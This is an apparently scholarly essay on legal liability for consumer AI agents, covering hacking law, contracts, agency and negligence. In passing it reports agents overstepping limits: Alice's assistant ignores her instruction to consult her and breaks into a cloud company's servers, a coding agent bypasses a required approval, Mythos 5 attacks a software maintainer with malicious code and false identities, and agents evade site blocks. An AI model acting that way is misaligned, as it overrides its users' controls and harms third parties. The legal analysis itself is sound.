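On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

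The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word as meaning a person. It concluded that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren* that accessing a computer means entering it. Here the user entered with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only received pictures and gave directions. California's computer-crime statute defines access more broadly, but the court held that it too is concerned with the person who enters or causes the entry, so Amazon's state claim was also likely to fail.

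The judges added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute against liability. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court regarded a degraded shopping experience as an abstract injury and thought users would blame the Assistant for it, since they had chosen to use it.

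The decision is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss, and that it left tort claims open. The court was also predicting who would probably win, so the case continues. But Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how the Act applies to such agents, so the reasoning matters beyond these two companies.

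On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. Its best argument, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a user may type only "order paper towels" without deciding to visit Amazon. Perplexity's software may then choose Amazon, use the stored login and click through to the checkout. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

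The paper-towel case still exposes a gap in the Act, which requires that the same person both access a system and intend to. If the user accesses Amazon without ever having had it in mind, it is hard to call the access intentional. Perplexity designed the software that chose the shop, but on the court's reasoning it did not access Amazon. The more an agent decides for itself, the less likely it is that anyone meets both conditions.

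### The site's right to exclude, and the user's exposure

Amazon told the court that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set the terms on which agents enter secure systems. Publishers had already warned of this. In a brief supporting Amazon, News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 publishers, argued that subscriptions and advertising both depend on distinguishing human readers from bots and blocking the bots. A paywall would protect much less if any agent could enter with a subscriber's password. But MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court* reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others argued that Amazon's reading would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses information on their websites.

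Amazon still has its right to exclude. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, and users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves relied on contract rather than hacking law. Technical blocks can be bypassed, though, and Perplexity's Comet browser got past Amazon's previous one in a day.

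A site's protection now also depends on where an agent runs. Cooley and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) both advise that an agent may still violate the Act if its developer's servers contact a website directly. Two agents could buy the same paper towels through the same account and put the same load on Amazon's servers, but only the one running on its developer's servers would expose the developer to a claim. This difference in liability doesn't reflect any difference in harm. A developer can avoid liability by routing traffic through its customers' computers, which may not help the website at all.

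It also makes customers the potential defendants in place of the developer. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users. The court wanted to spare users criminal liability, but its ruling identifies them as the people who enter Amazon's systems. Their risk under the Act is probably small, because they have valid logins and the Supreme Court was wary in *Van Buren* of criminalizing commonplace computer use. They face a larger risk in contract, because the Ninth Circuit expressly left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against them. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick of Techdirt compares this to the record industry's lawsuits against its own customers.

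Amazon would gain little from suing users over small purchases such as paper towels. It would have to prove what each user asked for and what the agent did, and HaystackID notes that much of that record may be on the AI company's servers, beyond the user's control. Closing users' accounts is cheaper, and a customer who lost an account could lose more than the purchase was worth.

### Consent or payment for entry

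Judge Chesney's injunction protected Amazon with a property rule, since Perplexity would have needed Amazon's consent to enter, no matter how much it offered to pay. Under a liability rule, the Assistant could enter without consent, and somebody would have to pay for any harm it caused. The Ninth Circuit adopted neither rule. On its reading of the Act, Perplexity needs no consent and owes nothing. Trespass to chattels comes closest to a liability rule here, but damages are not available under it for visits that leave the servers unharmed.

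Suppose an agent's visit saves a shopper $5 worth of time and costs Amazon $2 in server use and fraud checks. Under a property rule, Amazon could sell permission for between $2 and $5. Under a liability rule, the shopper or Perplexity would pay $2. The visit would go ahead under either rule, but a visit worth only $1 to the shopper would not. If there were no charge, the $1 visit would go ahead too.

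Now suppose that each agent visit also moves $6 of profit from Amazon to rival sellers. Under a property rule, Amazon would refuse any price below $8, so a visit worth $5 would not happen. But the $6 is only a transfer between sellers, so the visit would have produced a net gain of $3. A liability rule that covered only Amazon's other $2 loss would allow the visit, provided a court could distinguish the two kinds of loss.

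A property rule suits the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The companies are well placed to bargain because each knows who the other is, and a court would have to guess at the value of a worse shopping experience. Amazon compares itself to restaurants, which can choose whether to appear in a delivery app. But Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature buys from other retailers' websites, often without their knowledge or permission, and offers more than half a million products, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

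Bargaining gets harder when millions of users send agents to millions of sites. Goldman warns that if every site could set legal barriers by contract, people would risk liability in ordinary browsing unless they checked whether they had permission at each one. He also accepts that a site that has clearly refused access has a fair claim to legal support, and he sees no easy answer. A reasonable compromise would require the owner's consent to enter password-protected areas if the owner has refused that specific agent. On open pages, it would require only compensation for harm. This depends on agents identifying themselves, which Comet did not do.

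### Resources that nobody owns

Some of the most likely harms from consumer agents don't involve unauthorized access. An agent can lawfully use a shared resource, through requests that are each reasonable, until little is left for anyone else.

Suppose a town's restaurants have 90 tables on a Friday night, and 90 people each want one. Dinner is worth $50 to each of them. If everyone books one table, everyone eats. But one user's agent books three tables at different restaurants so that the user can pick a favourite at six o'clock, a choice worth an extra $10 to the user. Two other people find nothing available. The agent then releases the two spare tables, but so late that each has only a 50% chance of being taken. On average, one of the two people misses dinner, so others lose $50 for the user to gain $10.

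If every user has such an agent, the first 30 to reach the booking sites hold all 90 tables. They later release 60, but other diners book only 30 of those, and the rest stay empty.

| | Each user books one table | Each agent tries to hold three |
|---|---|---|
| People who dine with a choice of restaurant, at $60 each | 0 | 30 |
| People who dine without that choice, at $50 each | 90 | 30 |
| People who do not dine | 0 | 30 |
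| Total benefit to users | $4,500 | $3,300 |

The group is $1,200 worse off, not counting the restaurants' losses on 30 empty tables. Yet no user gains by trying to book only one table. Anyone early enough to get three is $10 better off than with one, whatever the others do, and anyone too late gets nothing either way.

The whole loss comes from tables that go unused. If an agent beats a slower human to the last table and its user eats there, one person's $50 dinner replaces another's, which may be unfair but costs the group nothing. The loss from unused tables also differs from Jones's loss at the chair auction, where the seller gained from the higher bid, because these bookings are free and nobody receives a payment that offsets the harm.

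Diners who miss out have no property claim because they never had a table. The restaurants might have a claim, or might charge for bookings, but their losses are separate from the diners'. Goldman recalls a similar 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software let brokers grab scarce concert tickets. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, but the fans who had missed out were not parties to the case.

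Agents cause a similar problem in queues. On a free telephone line, the wait limits demand for staff time because callers with trivial questions often hang up. An agent can hold for three hours with almost no effort from its user, so the wait no longer deters users who have one. The line fills with calls of little value, which hurts people without an agent most. Each call is an ordinary use of a service that invites calls, so neither conversion nor trespass applies.

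Volunteers who maintain free software are perhaps the most exposed. An agent can write a plausible bug report in a minute, and a maintainer may need an hour to find that the bug doesn't exist. Mythos 5's campaign against a maintainer involved malicious code and false identities, which might support other legal claims, but an honest, useless report involves neither. As in *Hamidi*, the sender takes up people's time without harming a computer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026 after a stream of worthless submissions, many of them written with AI. That removed one reason to send bad reports, but it also ended the rewards for researchers who had been sending good ones.

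## Contracts and agency law: who is bound, and who is left out

Contract law protects third parties who make a deal with an agent better than property law does. A shop that sells to an agent, or a hotel that takes its booking, has a contract with somebody and can claim its losses if that person backs out. A volunteer who loses an hour to an agent's useless bug report has no contract to claim under.

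### When an agent's deal binds its principal

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to restock paper cups, and the agent orders 50,000 when the café needs 5,000. The supplier turns away another customer to fill the order. If the owner can refuse the delivery at no cost, the supplier bears the loss, and the owner has little reason to give the agent a spending limit.

Under American statutes, the owner cannot escape a contract merely because no human approved the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms or knew about them. The federal E-SIGN Act bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent made it. This rule applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind, which courts still have to decide.

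They could treat the software as either a tool or a legal agent. Most lawyers treat it as a tool. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the café owner is in much the same position as someone who typed an extra zero.

Whether a human agent can bind the principal to a contract depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including steps the principal never spelled out. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service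 $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, since the boss stressed urgency and set no budget.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. If a firm has let its buyer place orders with a supplier for a year and then privately limits the buyer to $500, the supplier can still hold the firm to an ordinary $700 order.

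Desai and Riedl explain that if principals were not bound by their agents' contracts, they could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest. Suppose an agent makes ten purchases, of which five gain its principal $100 each and five lose $100 each. A principal who could cancel the bad ones would make $500 from trading that earned nothing overall. Five sellers would bear the cost of the cancelled orders, and sellers would soon stop dealing with agents.

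Treating software as a legal agent could leave sellers worse off than treating it as a tool. A human agent who exceeds their authority, or hides the fact that they are buying for someone else, can be personally liable to the seller. An AI agent has no money, so if the café owner could escape liability by showing that the agent had exceeded its authority, the supplier would have nobody to claim from. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who warns that agency law stops being useful just where the autonomy of AI systems causes the most trouble. Treating the agent as a tool makes the owner, who could have set the limit, liable for its mistakes, but this can be harsh when the mistake is enormous and the other side can see it.

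### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The leading case on such a mistake is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges, and the supply of offers gradually shrank.

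Maxime Boonen, director of the trading firm B2C2, wrote its software to keep working even when it found too few offers to calculate a price. It then offered to sell the currency ether for ten bitcoin per unit, about 250 times the market rate.

Some of Quoine's customers had borrowed ether. On 19 April, Quoine's system calculated the cost of buying it back at the few prices still on offer. The cost was high enough that the customers might not be able to repay, so the system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

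A court can release someone from a contract they entered because of a fundamental mistake if the other party knew about the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the ten-bitcoin price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority accepted this and upheld the trades. They also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, but not about the terms of the trades.

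Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He thought such a trader would obviously have seen that something had gone wrong, because Boonen had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 had not yet sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. The majority answered that the traders had chosen a system that gave nobody a final chance to review a deal, and that courts should not add one afterwards.

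The majority's test is hard to apply to today's agents. It depends on software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so that a court can trace a price back to the person who programmed it. The café owner typed a request for cups, and the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the café. None of them chose the quantity or the price. The trial judge had foreseen this difficulty and said the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own".

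The majority would also consider what the person running a program learns before the deal. This would cover a user who notices that an agent is exploiting a rival's broken price list and lets it continue, but not a user whose agent finds the list overnight without the user knowing. Mance's test would cover both, because it depends only on the facts of the deal and how a reasonable person would react to them. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) offers legislatures an optional rule close to his. This approach seems better for AI agents, though it would not help a buyer whose agent overpaid by 20%.

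The two approaches also create different incentives. The majority's approach exposed Quoine to a claim for some 3,000 bitcoin over a forgotten update. A claim that large is a powerful reason to be careful, but it far exceeds the real damage, since the trades mostly moved wealth from some traders to another. Under Mance's rule, such an oversight would cost Quoine much less, and traders would gain little from building agents to look for other people's errors.

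### Air Canada's chatbot

A company's software can also cause a loss by giving customers false information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

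In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

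Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision does little for people who are not customers. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service. If Moffatt had posted the chatbot's answer online and a reader had relied on it, the reader would have had a much weaker claim. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms excluded liability, but it lost that point because it never produced the terms, and a company that did produce them might win.

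Some businesses accept the cost of their software's errors without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to customers, and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. A charge for harm should work this way, because a company that pays for its software's mistakes has a reason to look for them.

### Disclaimers and the people outside the contract

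Under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. English and American law make an exception for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit, but standard software terms seldom give outsiders rights and often expressly exclude them. For instance, a developer's terms may forbid hacking. If a user breaks that rule, the developer can close the account, but the company whose servers the agent entered cannot sue for breach of the terms.

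Contracts determine how developers, deployers and users divide a loss among themselves. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. Providers often also cap what they owe a customer, and some require the customer to reimburse them for claims that third parties bring.

Suppose an agent causes a stranger a $50,000 loss, and both the developer and the user are legally liable for it. The user has $8,000 and pays $240 a year for the agent, and the contract caps the developer's liability to the user at one year's fees. If the stranger sues only the user, the stranger collects $8,000 and perhaps the $240 that the user can claim from the developer. At least $41,760 of the loss goes uncompensated.

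If the stranger sues the developer instead, the cap does not apply because the stranger never agreed to it, and the developer pays the full $50,000. A reimbursement clause may then let the developer take the user's $8,000, which still leaves the developer with a $42,000 loss and a strong reason to fix the agent.

Disclaimers do the most damage when the injured stranger has no good claim against anyone but the user. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. For most consumer agents, both criteria point to the companies in the supply chain. A bank that deploys an agent may be able to negotiate a fairer split of liability with its supplier, but a consumer must usually accept the terms or go without the product. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce unfair terms, but this protects the user more than the stranger.

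### Agency law and wrongs to strangers

Agency law also covers wrongs to people who never dealt with the agent. Under the Restatement rules that Kolt describes, a principal is liable for an agent's tort if the agent had actual authority for the conduct or if the principal approved it afterwards (ratification). A principal is also liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent.

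Alice had told her agent to ask her before any high-impact action, so breaking into the cloud company's servers was outside its actual authority. If the agent were a person, and Alice went to the class after learning the next morning how it had got her in, a court might treat her attendance as ratification. But software cannot commit a tort, so there may be nothing for her to ratify.

The rule on negligent selection and supervision fits software better because it concerns the principal's own conduct. A company could be at fault for giving a poorly tested agent access to its payment system. The rule is harder to use against Alice, who could not test the model and was asleep when it acted. It also covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

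Some rules make a principal's liability depend on how much control they have over the agent. An employer, for example, is usually liable for an employee's torts but not for those of an independent contractor. Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, objects that operators could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Suppose two firms run the same purchasing agent, but one spends $20,000 a year on staff who check its actions and the other spends nothing. A control test would expose the first firm to more liability.

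This is a good reason not to use a control test for AI agents, but it does not count against the negligence rule, under which a principal can be at fault for failing to supervise. The stranger would still have to prove that reasonable supervision would have prevented the harm. Partly for that reason, some reformers want principals to be liable for harm their agents cause, no matter how carefully the principals supervised them.

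### Whether agency law can discipline software

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work on AI agents. A bonus cannot motivate software that has no use for money, and training an agent to seek money would give it a reason to act against its principal. People cannot easily monitor an agent that works at superhuman speed, and an AI monitor may fail in the same ways as the agent it watches. Fines and prison do not deter software. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which incentives do little to correct.

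In one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer even though it could recognize, if asked, that this was harmful. Neither greed nor simple incompetence explains this behavior well.

Desai and Riedl agree that software is not a legal agent, but they make more use of agency law, treating it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as limiting an agent's authority, keeping its principal informed and telling outsiders whom they are dealing with. They criticize Kolt for judging enforcement by methods designed for people, and for neglecting outsiders who make contracts with agents. A human agent can hide a purchase from the boss, whereas engineers can build software that reports every purchase and has little room to disobey.

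Sellers have some control too, because an agent can buy only from a seller that cooperates. Programs often place orders through an API, an interface that accepts only certain kinds of request. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has worried about an agent that orders a thousand pizzas, but a pizzeria could set its API to reject any order for more than 20. Online commerce made up about 16% of US retail sales in mid-2024, and Desai and Riedl also point out that it already lets strangers trade at a distance, with card companies handling much of the risk of non-payment.

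This argument works well for people who trade with agents, but less well for others. An API protects only those who run one, and only if the agent uses it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission, and Perplexity's shopping agent reached Amazon by presenting itself as an ordinary browser. A volunteer who reads bug reports has no comparable way to limit how much time each one takes.

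Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to follow a human agent's fiduciary duties, above all the duty to put the principal's interests first. This would protect users but could leave third parties worse off. An agent that books three restaurant tables so that its user can choose at the last minute is being loyal. Agency law requires agents to obey only lawful instructions, but booking three tables is lawful. Kolt warns that aligning an agent with a single user ignores harm to everyone else. For instance, an agent running an online shop might stock products that badly damage the environment.

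These disagreements matter less for pricing harm than they seem to, because a legal charge influences people, not software. Kolt's proposals include liability for those who build and use agents. If those people expected to pay for the harm, they would also pay for ways to prevent it, including the engineering controls that Desai and Riedl favour.

### Letting agents bargain with strangers

A more optimistic view is that agents could create contracts between people who today have none. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making contracts. It deals mainly with markets, but Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies the idea to the side effects that people's activities have on others. If strangers don't bargain over harm because transaction costs are high, as Coase argued,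 agents that negotiate for almost nothing could settle many cases that never reach a court.

The website that loses five cents to each of 2,000 agents could have its own agent charge every visitor that amount and recover the whole $100. It could also offer entry for one cent at 3 a.m., when the servers are idle. Visits worth less than the charge would stop, and others would move to a cheaper hour. No judge would have to estimate the harm, because the site knows its own costs. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to lower the cost of finding out what people want, verifying who they are and enforcing what they agree. Contracts could then serve much of tort law's purpose before anyone suffered a loss.

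Bargaining of this kind depends on clear rights. A website can charge agents for entry only if it can lawfully and practically turn away those that do not pay, and a software maintainer has no right to be free of honest but useless reports. People who have a right to cause harm also have a reason to threaten it. If each report costs a maintainer $80 worth of time, someone could send out agents that demand $20 for every report they do not file. Extortion laws might stop that, but agents that book restaurant tables to resell them to diners who could not get one would do something similar, and easier bargaining would make this more profitable.

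The parties also have to find each other before the harm occurs. Alice's agent could have found the cloud company in time, but not the people whose files it exposed. And an agent that ignores an instruction to consult its own user seems unlikely to stop and negotiate with a stranger.

Even when negotiation takes little time or money, negotiators may misstate what a deal is worth to them. Suppose the faster route is worth $60 to a user and would cost the stranger $40. Any price in between would suit both. But the stranger's agent may guess that the user would pay more and hold out for $75, and the deal fails. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

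Agents may also lie outright, as Mythos 5 did when it invented people to pressure a maintainer. The same company may also supply the agents on both sides of a negotiation. Kolt raises this possibility for an ordinary sale, and it would be at least as troubling in a negotiation over harm, where the company might favour the customer who pays it more.

Agreement is hardest to reach when a harm affects many people. If 100 people each have an independent 99% chance of accepting an offer, the chance that all accept is about 37%. With 1,000 people, it falls to about 0.004%. An agent can send 1,000 offers in a second, but each recipient still has a reason to hold out for a larger share, like the landowners in Calabresi and Melamed's park example. If the victims have to pay to prevent the harm, agents could help by collecting pledges that take effect only when enough people have joined, although each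 victim would still prefer the others to pay.

Agents are most likely to succeed with posted prices for things like website access and delivery slots, where the owner is known, can refuse access and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. A person whose medical file leaks while an agent is working for a stranger had no chance to set a price, and will need to bring a claim in tort.

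## Negligence and product liability: who must compensate a stranger

A person whose medical file leaks because of somebody else's agent will usually have to sue in negligence, which requires neither a contract nor an intention to harm. The lawyers in IMDA's working group tested such a claim on Alice's case, in which her assistant broke into a cloud company's servers to book a class. Nearly everyone involved has a good defence. Alice told the agent with every new task to check with her before making purchases or opening sensitive data that she had not authorized. The cloud company had taken industry-standard security measures. The firm that built and sold the agent had banned illegal uses and warned customers that it might act unexpectedly.

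The hypothetical gives no dollar amounts, so suppose the cloud company loses $40,000 through the extra downtime and ten of the people whose files leaked lose $3,000 each to identity thieves. The total is $70,000. To recover any of it, the victims must establish a duty of care, a breach, causation, and a loss that is not too remote.

### Whether anyone owed the victims a duty

Singapore's courts recognize a duty of care if the defendant could have foreseen harm to the claimant, their relationship was close enough (a requirement called proximity), and no reason of public policy weighs against it. The group generally agreed that Alice and each supplier could foresee that their carelessness might harm outsiders, but proximity was harder to show. The firm that sold the agent had never dealt with the people whose files leaked, and owing them a duty would come close to owing one to everyone with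 data on a computer the agent might reach.

Some members thought that a company's control over an agent could establish the missing closeness to its victims. On this view, a company that decides what an agent can do, sells it to the public and keeps fixing its flaws after the sale ought to have the agent's potential victims in mind. Carmakers are a good precedent, since they owe a duty to pedestrians they will never meet. But those pedestrians suffer physical injury, while Alice's victims lost money and privacy, which courts are much slower to protect.

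Alice has a closer connection to the cloud company than her suppliers do, since she kept a document on its servers, but she has no connection with the other people who stored files there. The seller's warning could narrow the duty it owed to Alice, who had a chance to read it, but should count for much less against people who never saw it.

### What reasonable care would have required

The group judged each party's conduct by what that party controlled. The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell the firms that build on it where those safeguards fail. The seller could test how reliably the agent obeyed its users and let them approve or stop its actions. A claimant must identify a specific missing precaution and show that a reasonable company would have taken it. The supplier of the browser tool is the hardest to blame, because its software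 correctly clicked where the agent directed it. The supplier might be at fault if the agent had used a website notorious enough to block.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some would require only general precautions, such as testing for data leaks, because the developer's model is used in many products it knows nothing about. Others replied that nobody else has as much control over how the model behaves. The disagreement may not matter in Alice's case. Breaking into computers is a general risk, not one specific to booking classes, so a developer should test for it on either view.

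The group would compare Alice with a "reasonable non-technical user", and she probably meets that standard. She gave sensible instructions, and watching the agent all night would have defeated the purpose of having one. Her case would be much weaker if she had seen the agent break into something the week before.

If the cloud company had neglected its security, a court could reduce the compensation it receives, and the people whose files leaked could sue it. Members thought that whether the company should also have guarded against agents in particular might depend on whether it knew about or wanted their visits, and that the answer might change as agents become common.

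The group also accepted that the agent might have broken in even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Suppose a seller's agents commit five break-ins a year, each costing outsiders $70,000, and $200,000 of extra testing would prevent three of them. The testing would prevent $210,000 in losses, more than it costs, so a seller that skipped it would be negligent under the Learned Hand test. A seller that did the testing would owe nothing for the other two break-ins, and outsiders would bear the remaining $140,000. Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

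### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

A careless defendant is liable only if care would have prevented the loss. In the hypothetical, the agent's written reasoning shows that it identified the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but concluded that she was asleep and that the class might fill. If this record is accurate, a better-worded instruction would not have stopped the agent, so Alice's wording did not cause the loss. The same record would help a claimant against the developer or the seller, because it suggests that the agent understood its instructions and disregarded them. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, so a court that relied on the record might be accepting a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

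Even with an accurate record, a claimant would have to show which supplier's mistake led the agent to disregard Alice. Some members thought this nearly impossible. Nobody can say exactly how many examples would have trained a model properly, and outsiders can rarely check whether its makers labelled those examples correctly. Others replied that courts have always had to deal with difficult technical evidence. They may be right about large cases, but the expert evidence alone could cost more than the $3,000 each identity-theft victim lost.

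Herbosch proposes borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When it is unclear whether a doctor's mistake caused a patient's loss, some courts award the loss multiplied by the probability that it did. Suppose ten similar break-ins each cause a $70,000 loss, and better testing by a firm would have prevented four of them, but nobody can tell which four. Normally, a claimant must show that the firm's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Each of the ten claimants can show only a 40% probability, so the firm pays nothing. Under Herbosch's proposal, each would recover 40% of $70,000, or $28,000. The firm would pay $280,000 in total, which equals the losses from the four break-ins it caused.

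The proposal would work well for pricing harm, but it goes beyond what most courts now allow. The House of Lords refused to adopt the rule even for a delayed cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), and most American courts that accept it confine it to medicine. Doctors can also use survival statistics to estimate the probability. For an agent, someone could estimate it by replaying the incident with and without the missing precaution. The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer did something similar when they measured the effect of an explicit ban. Such tests are much easier to run on software than on patients, but the claimant would need access to the model and its logs, which the defendant usually controls.

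### Foreseeing the harm, but not how it happens

A loss is too remote if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen harm of that type, but the defendant does not have to foresee how the harm happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, so the House of Lords allowed the claim.

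IMDA applies the distinction to a company that uses an agent for trading. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that a trading agent will cause financial loss in some way. The company is liable for the theft if the court describes the type of harm as financial loss, but may escape liability if the court describes it as loss by theft. The cases give no exact rule for how broadly to describe the harm.

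The group considered it arguable that hacking a cloud company was an abnormal and disproportionate step for an assistant meant for daily errands. Some members answered that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so the suppliers and users had foreseen that an agent might do something unpredictable and had accepted that risk. Taken literally, that argument would make every loss foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The argument works better if it is confined to behaviour already seen in agents. Members had heard of a coding agent that needed approval from a company's head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval requirement and released its change. Alice's agent did much the same thing, so a supplier that knew of the earlier case could foresee an agent bypassing a person it could not reach.

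Foreseeability has become easier to prove since the group published its paper in May 2026. After the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, a developer can hardly claim it never imagined an agent entering a computer system to get information for a task. An ordinary user who does not follow such news might still make that claim.

The identity thieves complicate the claim because courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime. But thieves are the main reason leaking card details is dangerous, so their involvement should not automatically make the loss too remote.

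### Losses that are only financial

Alice's victims face another obstacle, which the working group did not discuss by name. In many countries, a claimant usually cannot recover in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby steel factory lost electricity for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal that was spoiling in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover another £1,767 for four batches that it had no power to melt, because that loss, though also caused by the power cut, did not result from damage to anything the factory owned.

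The same rule could defeat the entire $70,000 claim, because the agent did not physically damage the cloud company's servers and the identity thieves took money without injuring anyone. California has a similar rule. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence.

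Judges fear that liability would otherwise have no limit. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The rule against pure economic loss also has an economic rationale, which resembles Pigou's objection to counting price effects. If $25,000 of the cloud company's $40,000 loss is profit that a rival earned instead, that money has moved from one company to another. The remaining $15,000, perhaps for engineers' overtime and wasted electricity, is a real loss to society. Ideally, whoever caused the loss would pay $15,000, but they pay nothing under the rule and would pay $40,000 under full compensation.

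One exception is negligent misrepresentation, the claim that succeeded against Air Canada. Some American courts make another for stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the records of about 62,000 current and former employees from a Pennsylvania health company and used some to file false tax returns. The state's highest court let the employees' negligence claim proceed because the company had collected their data and allegedly stored it carelessly. That reasoning would help Alice's victims most against the cloud company, which stored their files, but that company had taken industry-standard care.

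Singapore has no general ban on recovering pure economic loss. Its courts apply the same test of foreseeability, proximity and policy to every kind of loss, so Alice's victims would have a better chance there than in London. But in the leading case, *Spandeck* (2007), a builder failed to recover money it said it had lost through a careless valuation of its work.

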